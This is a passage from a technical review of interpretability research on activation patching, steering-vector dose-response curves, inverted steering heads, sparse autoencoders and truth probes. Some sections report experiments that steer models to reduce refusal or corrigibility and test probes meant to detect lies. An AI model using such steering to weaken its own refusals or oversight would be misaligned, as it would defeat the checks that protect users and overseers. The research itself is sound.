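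The backup heads fit their label less well. Four of the eight closely resemble name movers, but for three of those the interaction with the name movers was at most 0.02 in size, so they matter about equally whether or not the name movers are present, as independent parts would. One of the three, head 0 in layer 9, couldn't have responded to the strongest name mover, because both are in the same layer and run in parallel. Other backups did behave as labelled. Removing head 2 in layer 10 lowered the readout by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the name movers were gone. Head 2 in layer 11 looks more like a counterweight, since it lowered the readout by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 without the name movers.

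The claim also has to say what replaces a removed part. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the head's output on another prompt, and they show that the interaction between a head and the rest of the model equals

$$\delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B ,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and $\bar H$ is an average curvature. This is the $a^\top H b$ of two added vectors, with the two vectors now set by the choice of replacement prompt. A replacement that merely swaps the two names makes both changes small, and one with three unrelated names makes them larger.

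With the unrelated names, the strongest name mover looks either minor or dominant, depending on the intervention. Removing it from a normal run lowers the metric by 0.29, while putting its normal output into a run on the replacement prompt raises it by 2.58. The difference of 2.28 measures the interaction between this head and everything else, but most papers report only one of the two numbers. Similarly, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that replacing one head at a time can entirely miss some interactions between pairs of heads, and that the remedy is to run the two missing interventions as well.

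The same experiments show that the circuit and the other heads do not contribute independently to the readout. Removing the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the readout by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the readout by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was removed. A single importance score for those heads would therefore have the wrong sign in one of the two cases.

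## Scaling a direction and averaging several

A researcher can multiply a steering vector by any coefficient, run the model on the same prompts at a series of coefficients, and plot the readout against the coefficient. The vector and layer stay the same throughout, and the result is a dose-response curve. People who say that a vector "works" may mean that it meets any of three standards, and the curve shows which ones it meets.

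Under the strictest standard, the effect is proportional to the dose, so one measurement predicts all the others. A weaker standard asks only that the effect be monotonic, meaning that more steering always produces more of the behaviour. The weakest asks for a window, a range of doses at which the behaviour appears and the text is still usable. Here are three invented formality vectors, with their effects in logits:

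| Dose | Proportional | Monotonic | Works within a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 16 | 5.5 | 0 |

Only the first passes the scaling check, although all three look successful at dose 2. With the third, a dose of 4 produces less formality than a dose of 2.

### Fifty behaviours at up to twenty times the vector

Most behaviours seem to meet only the weakest standard when a judge scores the text. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, formatting habits, deception and impressions of public figures. They built each vector from 200 examples, applied it at strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

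Trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then fell, though they kept rising for a minority of behaviours, mostly those involving formatting. Coherence and relevance fell as steering strength increased, to nearly zero at the highest strengths. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when Bas and Novak prompted a model to show the behaviour instead.

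As with Subbiah and colleagues' combined styles, the fall may come from incoherent text rather than a weaker effect. Plotting the trait scores of coherent answers separately would help show whether the effect weakens or the scores stop measuring it.

It is also unclear which behaviours steer best. In the dose experiment, personas such as pirates reached some of the highest peaks, and personality traits peaked lower. In the comparison with prompting, however, personality traits averaged higher than personas (90.8 versus 67.1).

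Bas and Novak also found, for a vegan persona, that vectors built from more examples performed best at higher doses. They attribute this to the greater stability of a vector built from more data. However, they report that the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples. A shorter vector needs a higher dose to shift activations by the same amount, so some of the apparent tolerance for higher doses may only reflect the vector's shorter length. Reporting the dose multiplied by the vector's length would remove this ambiguity.

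### One word's probability can rise and fall

An inverted U can arise without a non-linear network. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives one in a model whose logits are exactly linear in the dose. The model stores one vector for each context, multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the mean vector of the contexts that belong to a concept minus the mean vector of those that don't.

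For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability in the first group of contexts minus its average in the second. Steering at dose $\alpha$ then reweights the original probabilities $p_0$:

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar M_\alpha ,$$

where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over the steered model's predictions. As the dose grows, probability moves to tokens with high $M$, so this average rises. A token gains probability while its own $M$ is above the average and loses it once the average has overtaken it. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ gain at every dose.

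Suppose an email can close with "Cheers", "Regards" or "Sincerely", with $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2.

| Dose | "Cheers" | "Regards" | "Sincerely" | Either formal word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% | 71% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% | 98% |
| 6 | under 1% | 4% | 95% | over 99% |

The logit gap between "Regards" and "Cheers" grows by exactly 1 for each unit of dose, so it passes a scaling check. The probability of a formal closing follows an S-shaped curve, and the probability of "Regards" rises and then falls. The effect of a single vector can therefore look proportional, monotonic or limited to a range of doses, depending on which output is measured.

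The theory also explains why there is often a useful range of doses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure damage by cross-entropy, or how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Training has already minimized cross-entropy, so its slope is zero at dose zero, and at small doses the damage grows with the square of the dose. The benefit at first grows roughly in proportion to the dose. Halving a small dose therefore keeps about half of the benefit and removes about three quarters of the damage.

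No direction can pass the scaling check at very large doses in a standard language model, because the model rescales its activations to a fixed size before using them. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length $\alpha$ to an activation of length 10 and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a component of $\alpha/\sqrt{100+\alpha^2}$ along the added vector. Doubling $\alpha$ from 5 to 10 increases this component by 58%, but doubling it from 20 to 40 adds only 8%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the dose grows without limit, the logits approach values that depend on the steering direction and not on the prompt.

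Their experiments on eleven models and twelve concepts broadly agree with the theory. The probabilities of individual words rose and fell, the cross-entropy was U-shaped near zero and flat at large doses, and the share of answers showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token. The tokens that dominated at large doses had the most extreme values of $M$ only when steering was at the final layer, so the mechanism explains steering at middle layers less well.

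The S-shaped curve may differ from Bas and Novak's inverted U because the judges had different tasks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked theirs only whether the concept was present, so an answer that keeps repeating "happiness" might well count as joyful. A judge grading how well the answer expresses joy would probably mark it down.

### The same dose in a chat and in an agent

A dose-response curve is also specific to the setting where it was measured. Researchers usually choose a dose in single-turn chat, but companies increasingly run models as agents, which call tools over many turns. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports full curves in both settings for eight combinations of model and steering task.

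Earlier work compared a vector's effect in agents and in chat with a single ratio, the agent effect divided by the chat effect at the same dose. If both effects were proportional to the dose, this ratio would be constant. Instead, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 10.1 down to 0.84 for one task on Qwen2.5-7B. In all five combinations that Pinto could score, the vector had a stronger effect in the agent than in chat at one dose and a weaker effect at another, and in four of them the change with dose exceeded the noise.

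This shows that the share of answers with the behaviour is not proportional to the dose. A share cannot exceed 100%, so effects on logits, which have no such ceiling, might scale better. In practice, whether a ratio makes a model look easier or harder to steer can depend on the dose at which it is taken.

Pinto instead compares midpoints, the doses at which each fitted curve is halfway between its two ends. Dose units differ between models, so only the last column is comparable across rows.

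| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one task | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, another task | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

Most models needed a smaller dose as agents than in chat. Llama showed the only clear increase, and it is no longer distinguishable from zero under a stricter rule about which doses to include. In all five combinations tested, shifting the chat curve along the dose axis fitted the agent curve better than stretching it vertically, though in three of them the shape also changed.

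One excluded case shows how a fitted curve can mislead. For another task on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response was near its maximum at dose 30 and back to zero at dose 43. Only 23% of the answers were coherent at dose 30, and 1% at dose 43. The fitting procedure assumes a curve that only rises or only falls, and it put the midpoint at 37.1, where the response was collapsing. By that estimate, the agent needed a dose 20 units higher than the chat model did, but based on where the observed response first reached its halfway point, the agent needed a dose 3.6 units lower.

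### Flat regions in activation space

The scaling check can fail at low doses for a different reason. The activations that a model normally computes lie in regions, called activation plateaus, where small changes have almost no effect on the output.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in 50 steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and measured how far the model's final activation moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" replacing "very". The output barely moved at first, jumped near the middle and then barely moved again. The logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve, so measuring logits instead of probabilities would not make this response linear. For prompts with similar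 meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the change was close to linear.

The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly, so training produces the plateaus. The plateaus were less pronounced when the intervention was at layer 7 instead of layer 1, and Janiak and colleagues did not find the same pattern in Gemma models.

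Near a plateau, the result of a scaling check can vary widely with the doses compared. If doses of 2, 4 and 8 have effects of 0.1, 3 and 3.2, doubling the dose from 2 to 4 multiplies the effect by 30, while doubling it from 4 to 8 multiplies it by 1.07.

### Why a network might ignore small inputs

Superposition could explain this behavior. Because the features' directions overlap, each active feature causes small false readings of others. If formality and politeness have a cosine of 0.1, a formality of 10 registers as a politeness of 1. Errors would accumulate in a network that computes with such readings, so in theory it should suppress small readings and pass on large ones. Suppose it ignores politeness readings below 3 and responds in proportion to the amount above 3. Adding politeness in doses of 2, 4 and 8 then has effects of 0, 1 and 5, so the scaling check fails even though the model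 represents politeness exactly as a direction.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for a sign of this in six models. If the network treats real features specially, a push along one feature should escape the plateau sooner than an equally long push split between two. They turned activations at an early layer towards one candidate direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how far they had to turn before the output changed by a set amount. If $x$ and $y$ are the parts of the push along the two directions, and $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the amounts needed along each direction alone, they fit

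$$\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^p + \left(\frac{y}{y_0}\right)^p = 1 .$$

With $p=2$, the boundary is an ellipse and mixtures work as well as single directions. With $p>2$, mixtures have to go further.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as wealth or gender. It was 2.19 for SAE features and 2.16 for directions found by maximising the effect on later layers. Three kinds of control, including differences between randomly paired activations, gave values between 1.97 and 2.02. The result for contrasting prompts held in the other five models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, $p$ fell from 2.4 to 2.0.

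The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture must be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as long as a single direction, or about 5% longer at $p=2.3$. In a toy network built to correct errors, the true features gave $p$ values of 3 to 3.4, or 12–15% longer, while directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. The $p$ values in language models might be low because the candidate directions are imperfect.

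The plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness to unusual activations, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge. A linear network could also produce $p>2$ for a pair of directions whose effects on later layers partly cancel. Reversing one direction in each pair would be a useful control, because it would turn that cancellation into reinforcement. Early attempts to find features by maximising $p$ also turned up directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

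Error correction does not explain every failed scaling check. It predicts a response that is flat at first and then steep, so a response that weakens from the first dose onwards, or that reverses, needs another explanation.

### Eight hundred ways to write code

If each of several steering vectors makes a model write code, then under the averaging check, their average should too. In a 2024 experiment, the average seemed to fail this check badly.

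A researcher started with a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, answer in Python. The researcher then searched for more vectors that produced the same activations eight layers later, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python. Their lengths were around 20, and when the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model answered in ordinary prose.

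Averages of the new vectors worked badly, and it looked as if the vectors did not combine. But averaging perpendicular vectors makes them shorter. For $n$ vectors of length $a$, all the dot products between different vectors are zero, so

$$\left\lVert \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i \right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert v_i\rVert^2 = \frac{a^2}{n},$$

and the average has length $a/\sqrt n$. With $a = 20$:

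| Vectors averaged | Length of the average | Length each vector contributes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Code |
| 2 | 14.1 | 10 | Sometimes code |
| 3 | 11.5 | 6.7 | No code |
| 8 | 7.1 | 2.5 | Not reported |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1 | No code |

An average of eight vectors is about as short as the single vectors that had stopped working. After a reader pointed this out, the researcher multiplied each average of $n$ vectors by $\sqrt n$, which restored its length to 20, and the model wrote code again. The same shrinkage weakened the averaged style vectors that Subbiah and colleagues tested.

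The shrinkage would not have mattered if the response had been linear, because each of the 20 vectors would have contributed a twentieth of its effect, and together they would have produced as much code as one vector at full length. So the averaging check failed for the same reason as the scaling check. The model responds strongly at length 20 and hardly at all at length 7, so an average of length 4.5 was bound to do nothing. The failure was not evidence that the directions can't be combined.

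Explanations of the coding vectors differ in what they predict about averages. One explanation is that there is a single true coding direction and every vector contains a little of it. The amount must be small because the squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular vectors sum to at most 1. For 800 vectors, the typical cosine is therefore at most about 0.035, which gives a vector of length 20 a component of about 0.7 along the shared direction. Averaging keeps this component at 0.7 while the rest shrinks, so if only this component matters, the plain average should work as well as any one vector.

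Another suggestion was that each vector makes the model plan to use one particular word that is common in code. The sum of several such vectors need not be another vector of this kind, so this suggestion gives no reason to expect either kind of average to work. A third possibility is that each vector works only above its own minimum length. A fourth is that only the total length of the added vector matters, as long as it stays among the coding directions.

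| Explanation | Plain average | Average multiplied by $\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | Works | Works |
| One vector per code word | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Each vector needs a minimum length | Fails from about 3 vectors | Fails from about 9 vectors |
| Total length matters | Fails once too short | Works |
| Observed | Fails | Works |

Total length explains the results best, provided that the rescaled averages worked for more than eight vectors. It would also explain the mixed results with two vectors if the minimum length is about 14. Steering with a single coding vector at lengths of 11.5 and 14.1 would test this directly. If the shorter length produced no code and the longer one sometimes did, averaging would have had no effect beyond changing the length.

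There may be so many coding vectors because the model stores a common concept redundantly, or because the search found artificial inputs that happen to trigger coding. The vectors' unusual lengths suggest artificial inputs, but the search did not limit length, and the vectors also worked on other prompts. One could test this by recording the model's activations while it writes code in response to an ordinary request and looking for these directions in them. These findings rest mostly on reading sampled answers from one small model, so the exact counts and cutoffs are rough.

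### When the training examples disagree

A difference-of-means vector is itself an average, so it shrinks in the same way when its training examples disagree. Each pair of training examples gives one difference between activations. If $n$ differences all have length $a$ and the average cosine between two of them is $c$, their mean has length

$$a\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}} .$$

Perpendicular differences have $c=0$, which gives $a/\sqrt n$ again. With many examples the length approaches $a\sqrt c$.

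Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this shrinkage in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours and attitudes, with 500 pairs each. A typical difference was about twice as long as the mean for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences had been perpendicular to each other, a typical difference would have been about 22 times as long as the mean. The formula gives an average cosine between two differences of about 0.25 for the easiest behaviours and less than about 0.06 for the hardest.

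Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. When the differences all have the same length, it equals the length of the mean divided by that length, so the same figures correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how well agreement predicts success on these datasets. Steering moved the logit difference in the intended direction on average, but in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. An average dose-response curve can therefore rise steadily while many of the individual curves fall. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

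Vector length could explain part of this relationship. Braun and colleagues applied each vector at its natural length, so a vector whose training examples disagreed gave a weaker push at the same dose. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would remove this difference. Length is unlikely to explain the reversals, since a weak push in a good direction should reduce the effect rather than reverse it.

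Raising the agreement also doesn't seem to improve steering by itself. The thesis compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree more closely, but none of the seven was consistently better at steering. Perhaps the differences agreed because all the prompts contained the same added text, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about the behaviour. When agreement is high, the mean represents its training pairs well, but those pairs may still differ in something other than the intended concept.

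Agreement also predicts steerability in models other than Llama 2. Bhattarai and Alhanai found correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 between the two in six newer models, so agreement accounts for 40–67% of the variation. They also divided the gap between the group means by the scatter within groups, and this ratio predicted steerability slightly better overall. But Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (−0.045) between separation and trait scores across their 50 behaviours. The two results are not directly comparable, because Bas and Novak's measure of separation did not account for scatter and they scored free text instead of logits. The successful predictions all come from multiple-choice questions, where a vector can shift the answer without a whole paragraph having to stay coherent.

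## Reversing a direction and negating a statement

Researchers use the word "negation" for two different checks. Subtracting a steering vector should have the opposite effect of adding it, and inserting "not" into a sentence should flip a truth probe's output. The steering check changes the activations directly and keeps the text fixed, while the probe check changes the text and has the model compute new activations, so passing one is no evidence that a claim will pass the other.

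For steering, the exact prediction is $f(v)+f(-v)=0$. This fails easily when the scale has a floor. Feng and colleagues' nervousness scores, for example, started too low to fall as far as they rose. Most uses of steering only require that adding the vector gives more of the concept and subtracting it gives less. Even this sometimes fails, either because a vector with the right average effect moves particular inputs the wrong way or because the average effect itself is backwards.

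### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies of steering mostly reported averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat, Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat and 40 multiple-choice datasets on personas and risky behaviours, and steered each question at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5. Each question's steerability is again the slope of the line fitted to the logit difference, here between the answer that shows the behaviour and the other answer. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

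Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several they made up almost half. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, give the range of this share in Tan and colleagues' results as 3% to 50%. The slopes formed a single cluster where steering worked well, as for a model's willingness to accept correction, but often formed two where it worked badly, and sometimes one of the two was negative.

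The format of the questions is part of the cause. Suppose a vector adds 1 logit to the answer that shows the behaviour and 1.5 logits to whichever answer has the letter B. The readout then rises by 2.5 when the behaviour is answer B and falls by 0.5 when it is answer A. The average effect is +1, yet the readout moves the wrong way on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found such biases towards A or B, and towards "Yes" or "No". The biases explained much of the variation in slope in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. They are surprising because Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters when they built the vectors, so any preference for a letter should have cancelled in the average.

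Steerability can't detect a failure of exact negation. When the doses are symmetric around zero, the slope of the fitted line is

$$\frac{\sum_{\lambda>0} \lambda\,\left[f(\lambda v) - f(-\lambda v)\right]}{2\sum_{\lambda>0}\lambda^2},$$

and the sum $f(\lambda v)+f(-\lambda v)$ appears nowhere in it. With doses of −1, 0 and 1, a vector that moves the readout by −2 and +2 has a slope of 2, and so does a vector that moves it by 0 and +4. Only the first passes the negation check. Anyone with the seven readings can compute the missing sum at no extra cost.

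### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

Torop and colleagues found a different kind of reversal in attention heads. For each head, they subtracted the mean output on text without a concept from the mean output on text with it. They measured how well the resulting vector detects the concept by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. Some vectors with an AUROC above 0.9 reliably suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted. They call these inverted steering vectors.

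The study covered corrigibility (accepting correction), wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness, each in Olmo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. On multiple-choice questions, Torop and colleagues steered every head whose AUROC passed a cutoff, usually 0.85, at more than 40 doses between −200 and 200. They discarded doses that produced invalid answers or the same letter over 80% of the time. For each of the 15 model-concept pairs, they picked the three vectors with the largest inverted effects among those whose score tended to fall as the dose rose. They also picked three ordinary vectors per pair in the same way, and measured all 90 vectors again on new questions.

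One of the 45 inverted vectors, for wealth-seeking in Qwen, detected the concept with an AUROC of 0.97, and the model's score for wealth-seeking fell at every step as the dose rose. Torop and colleagues selected the 45 as strong cases, so their number can't be used to estimate how common inversion is. An appendix gives counts for one model, Gemma, covering all its candidate vectors pooled over the five concepts. A vector counts as strong there if the score rises or falls almost steadily with dose and the effect reaches a given size.

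| Gemma 3 12B | Candidates | Inverted, effect at least 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 | Ordinary, effect at least 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 / 42 / 21 | 95 / 52 / 32 |
| Whole layers | 91 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 8 |

Strong inverted effects appeared in 16% of the head vectors, and strong ordinary effects in 18%. Even when a head in Gemma detects the concept well and has a strong effect, guessing the direction of that effect is little better than chance. Inversion is rarer and weaker for whole layers, where most researchers steer. Torop and colleagues also found one inverted head each in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, but there are no counts for models other than Gemma.

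Heads that oppose other heads could explain this pattern. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be a head's average outputs with and without the concept, and let $g$ be the slope of the readout with respect to the head's output. For a small dose, the effect of adding the vector is

$$f(\mu_+ - \mu_-) \approx g^\top\mu_+ - g^\top\mu_- ,$$

which is how much more the head contributes to the concept when the concept is present. A negative value means that the head pushes against the concept just when other parts are expressing it, as the suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small do. Such a head detects the concept well because it responds to it.

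The same idea would explain why whole layers rarely invert. If one head contributes +2 and another cancels 70% of it by contributing −1.4, the layer's total is +0.6, which has the expected sign. Torop and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by measuring what each inverted head contributes to the answer on ordinary text.

An inverted vector can also satisfy $f(v)+f(-v)=0$. If adding it lowers the readout by 2 and subtracting it raises the readout by 2, the sum is zero. The equation tests only for symmetry, so the sign needs a separate test.

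### Why only one of the reversals has an easy fix

Changing the sign of the dose fixes an inverted vector, but not one that moves only some inputs the wrong way. If a vector moves 30% of questions the wrong way, its negative moves the other 70% the wrong way. The two problems also seem to have different causes. Reversals on individual inputs are most common when a vector has low directional agreement or separates the two groups poorly, while inverted vectors separate them well. However, Torop and colleagues report averages over questions, so an inverted vector may still move some inputs the usual way.

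The direct way to find the sign is to steer with each head and score the text, which is slow. Torop and colleagues found a cheaper way that needs no generated text. They add a head's vector at several doses and record how far the outputs of later heads move along those heads' own concept vectors. For one later head, the response at dose $\alpha$ is

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\text{average shift along the later head's concept vector}}{\text{normal spread along that vector}} .$$

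The score is the slope of $\kappa_\alpha$ against $\alpha$, averaged over all the later heads that detect the concept well. A negative score means that later heads respond as if the concept were absent. A random ordinary vector scored higher than a random inverted one 91% of the time. Classifying the 90 vectors by the sign of the score alone was only 82% accurate, even though these were strong cases. For 128 heads in Gemma, the calculation takes 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 127 hours for generating text.

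They then used the score to correct Inference-Time Intervention, a popular method that steers the heads with the highest AUROC, all with the same sign. The corrected version reverses every head with a negative score. It beat the original on open-ended answers, graded by a language model, in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered each model and concept in both directions. The gains ranged from 0.9% to 138%. The smallest are probably noise. One of the smaller test sets has about 150 questions and a standard deviation of 0.9 between answers, so the standard error of an average score is about 0.07 on the four-point scale.

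All three failures were in Qwen. In one, the goal was to reduce refusal from an unsteered score of 2.66. The original method reduced it to 2.21, but the corrected version raised it to 2.72. With a different cutoff for the later heads, the corrected version reduced it to 2.44, still a smaller reduction than the original method's.

A smaller experiment on refusal in Gemma, where the unsteered score was 2.45, compared three ways of handling the inverted heads.

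| Treatment of inverted heads | Score when promoting refusal | Score when suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with the usual sign | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Leave out | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Steer with the opposite sign | 3.18 | 2.15 |

With the usual sign, steering had almost no effect, as expected if the ordinary and inverted heads cancelled each other out. If effects added and reversed exactly, leaving out the inverted heads would give 2.83 and 2.31, halfway between the other two rows. The measured values, 2.73 and 2.26, are close. This is only suggestive, because the methods used different heads and doses. When promoting refusal, for example, the usual method steered 16 heads at a dose of 3, while the corrected one steered 128 heads at a dose of 1.

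### Sparse autoencoders have no minus sign

Researchers sometimes explain a steering vector by passing it through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and reading off the active features. A vector for formal tone should represent less slang as well as more courtesy, because it is the average activation on formal text minus the average on informal text. But an SAE's feature strengths are never negative, so it cannot represent "less slang".

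*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) measured how much this matters for a corrigibility vector in Gemma 2 2B. Of the features active on the training prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without corrigibility. The SAE gives such features a strength of zero in the steering vector, which makes them look irrelevant. A negative amount of one feature can also show up as a positive amount of another that points the opposite way. One feature appeared in the explanation for this reason alone, although it was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

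Steering vectors are also much shorter than ordinary activations, so the SAE's built-in offsets outweigh them. Mayne and colleagues passed in a vector of zeros and got nearly the same explanation as for the corrigibility vector, with the top feature at a strength of 89 for the zero vector and 95 for the corrigibility vector. The reversed vector is just as short, so it would probably get much the same explanation, although it should have the opposite effect. Mayne and colleagues suggest passing the two groups of activations through the SAE separately and subtracting the results, which allows negative feature strengths, but they had not yet tried it.

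### Building negation into a probe's training

A truth probe should give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to 1. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this check into a training method. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels for which statements are true. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", attaches the answer "Yes" to make one text, $x^+$, and the answer "No" to make another, $x^-$, and records the model's activation on each. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the answer word itself is harder to detect. Finally, it trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise

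$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not sum to 1. The second stops the probe from returning 0.5 for everything, which would make the first term 0 and the second 0.25. A probe that returns 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that returns 1 and 0 has no loss.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. But CCS's training loss does not determine which end of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one for each test set, so no result could fall below 50%.

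Passing the negation check is no evidence that a CCS probe detects truth, because CCS trains the probe to pass it. Suppose a probe returns 1 for $x^+$ and 0 for $x^-$ when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms of the loss are then exactly zero, and the same is true for any other yes-or-no property of the question. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS conditions, and reports experiments in which methods like CCS found a prominent feature other than knowledge. Whether this happens in a given model depends on which features are easy to find in its activations.

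### Probes that fail on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on simple sentences and their negations, using the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50–57% of the time. Most had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation. In the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each were true.

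Subtracting the averages would have prevented this for a linear probe, at least on the training pairs, because it makes the average score before conversion to a probability the same for both groups. But the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer, which let them use differences in the shape of the two groups as well as their centres. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar accuracy from the other versions they tried, so the hidden layer explains how the probes found the negation but perhaps not why CCS failed.

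They also tested probes trained on labelled data, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. These are the accuracies for probes on the last layer.

| Test statements | Affirmative | Negated, no negation in training | Negated, some negation in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Companies | 72% | 56% | 57% |

A probe that ignored "not" completely would be wrong on a negated fact whenever it was right on the original, so its accuracy would be about 17%. The actual accuracy was 41%, which is higher but still short of success. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a property that merely correlates with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation.

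The last column is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it looks. They trained the probes on all the affirmative datasets, about 16,000 statements, plus 550 negated statements about companies, and then tested them on negated facts. Only 3% of the training data had a negation, so a probe could do well in training while getting most of the negated statements wrong.

### Two directions for truth

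Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that models do have a general direction for truth, but that affirmative statements alone can't isolate it. They described the activation for a statement on a given topic as

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ points towards truth for affirmative statements and towards falsehood for negated ones.

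| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is the truth value of the sentence with "not" removed, so $t_P$ can be read as a second, ordinary feature that records whether Paris and France belong together, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not". On this reading, the model stores two facts additively, much as the Othello model's representation of the board turned out to be additive once researchers had found the right concept. If the two concepts are instead truth and negation, $t_P$ is their interaction term (divided by four), and additivity fails.

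The equation also predicts when a probe will fail. A difference-of-means probe built from affirmative statements is $2(t_G + t_P)$. The gap between true and false negated statements is $2(t_G - t_P)$, so the probe separates them by

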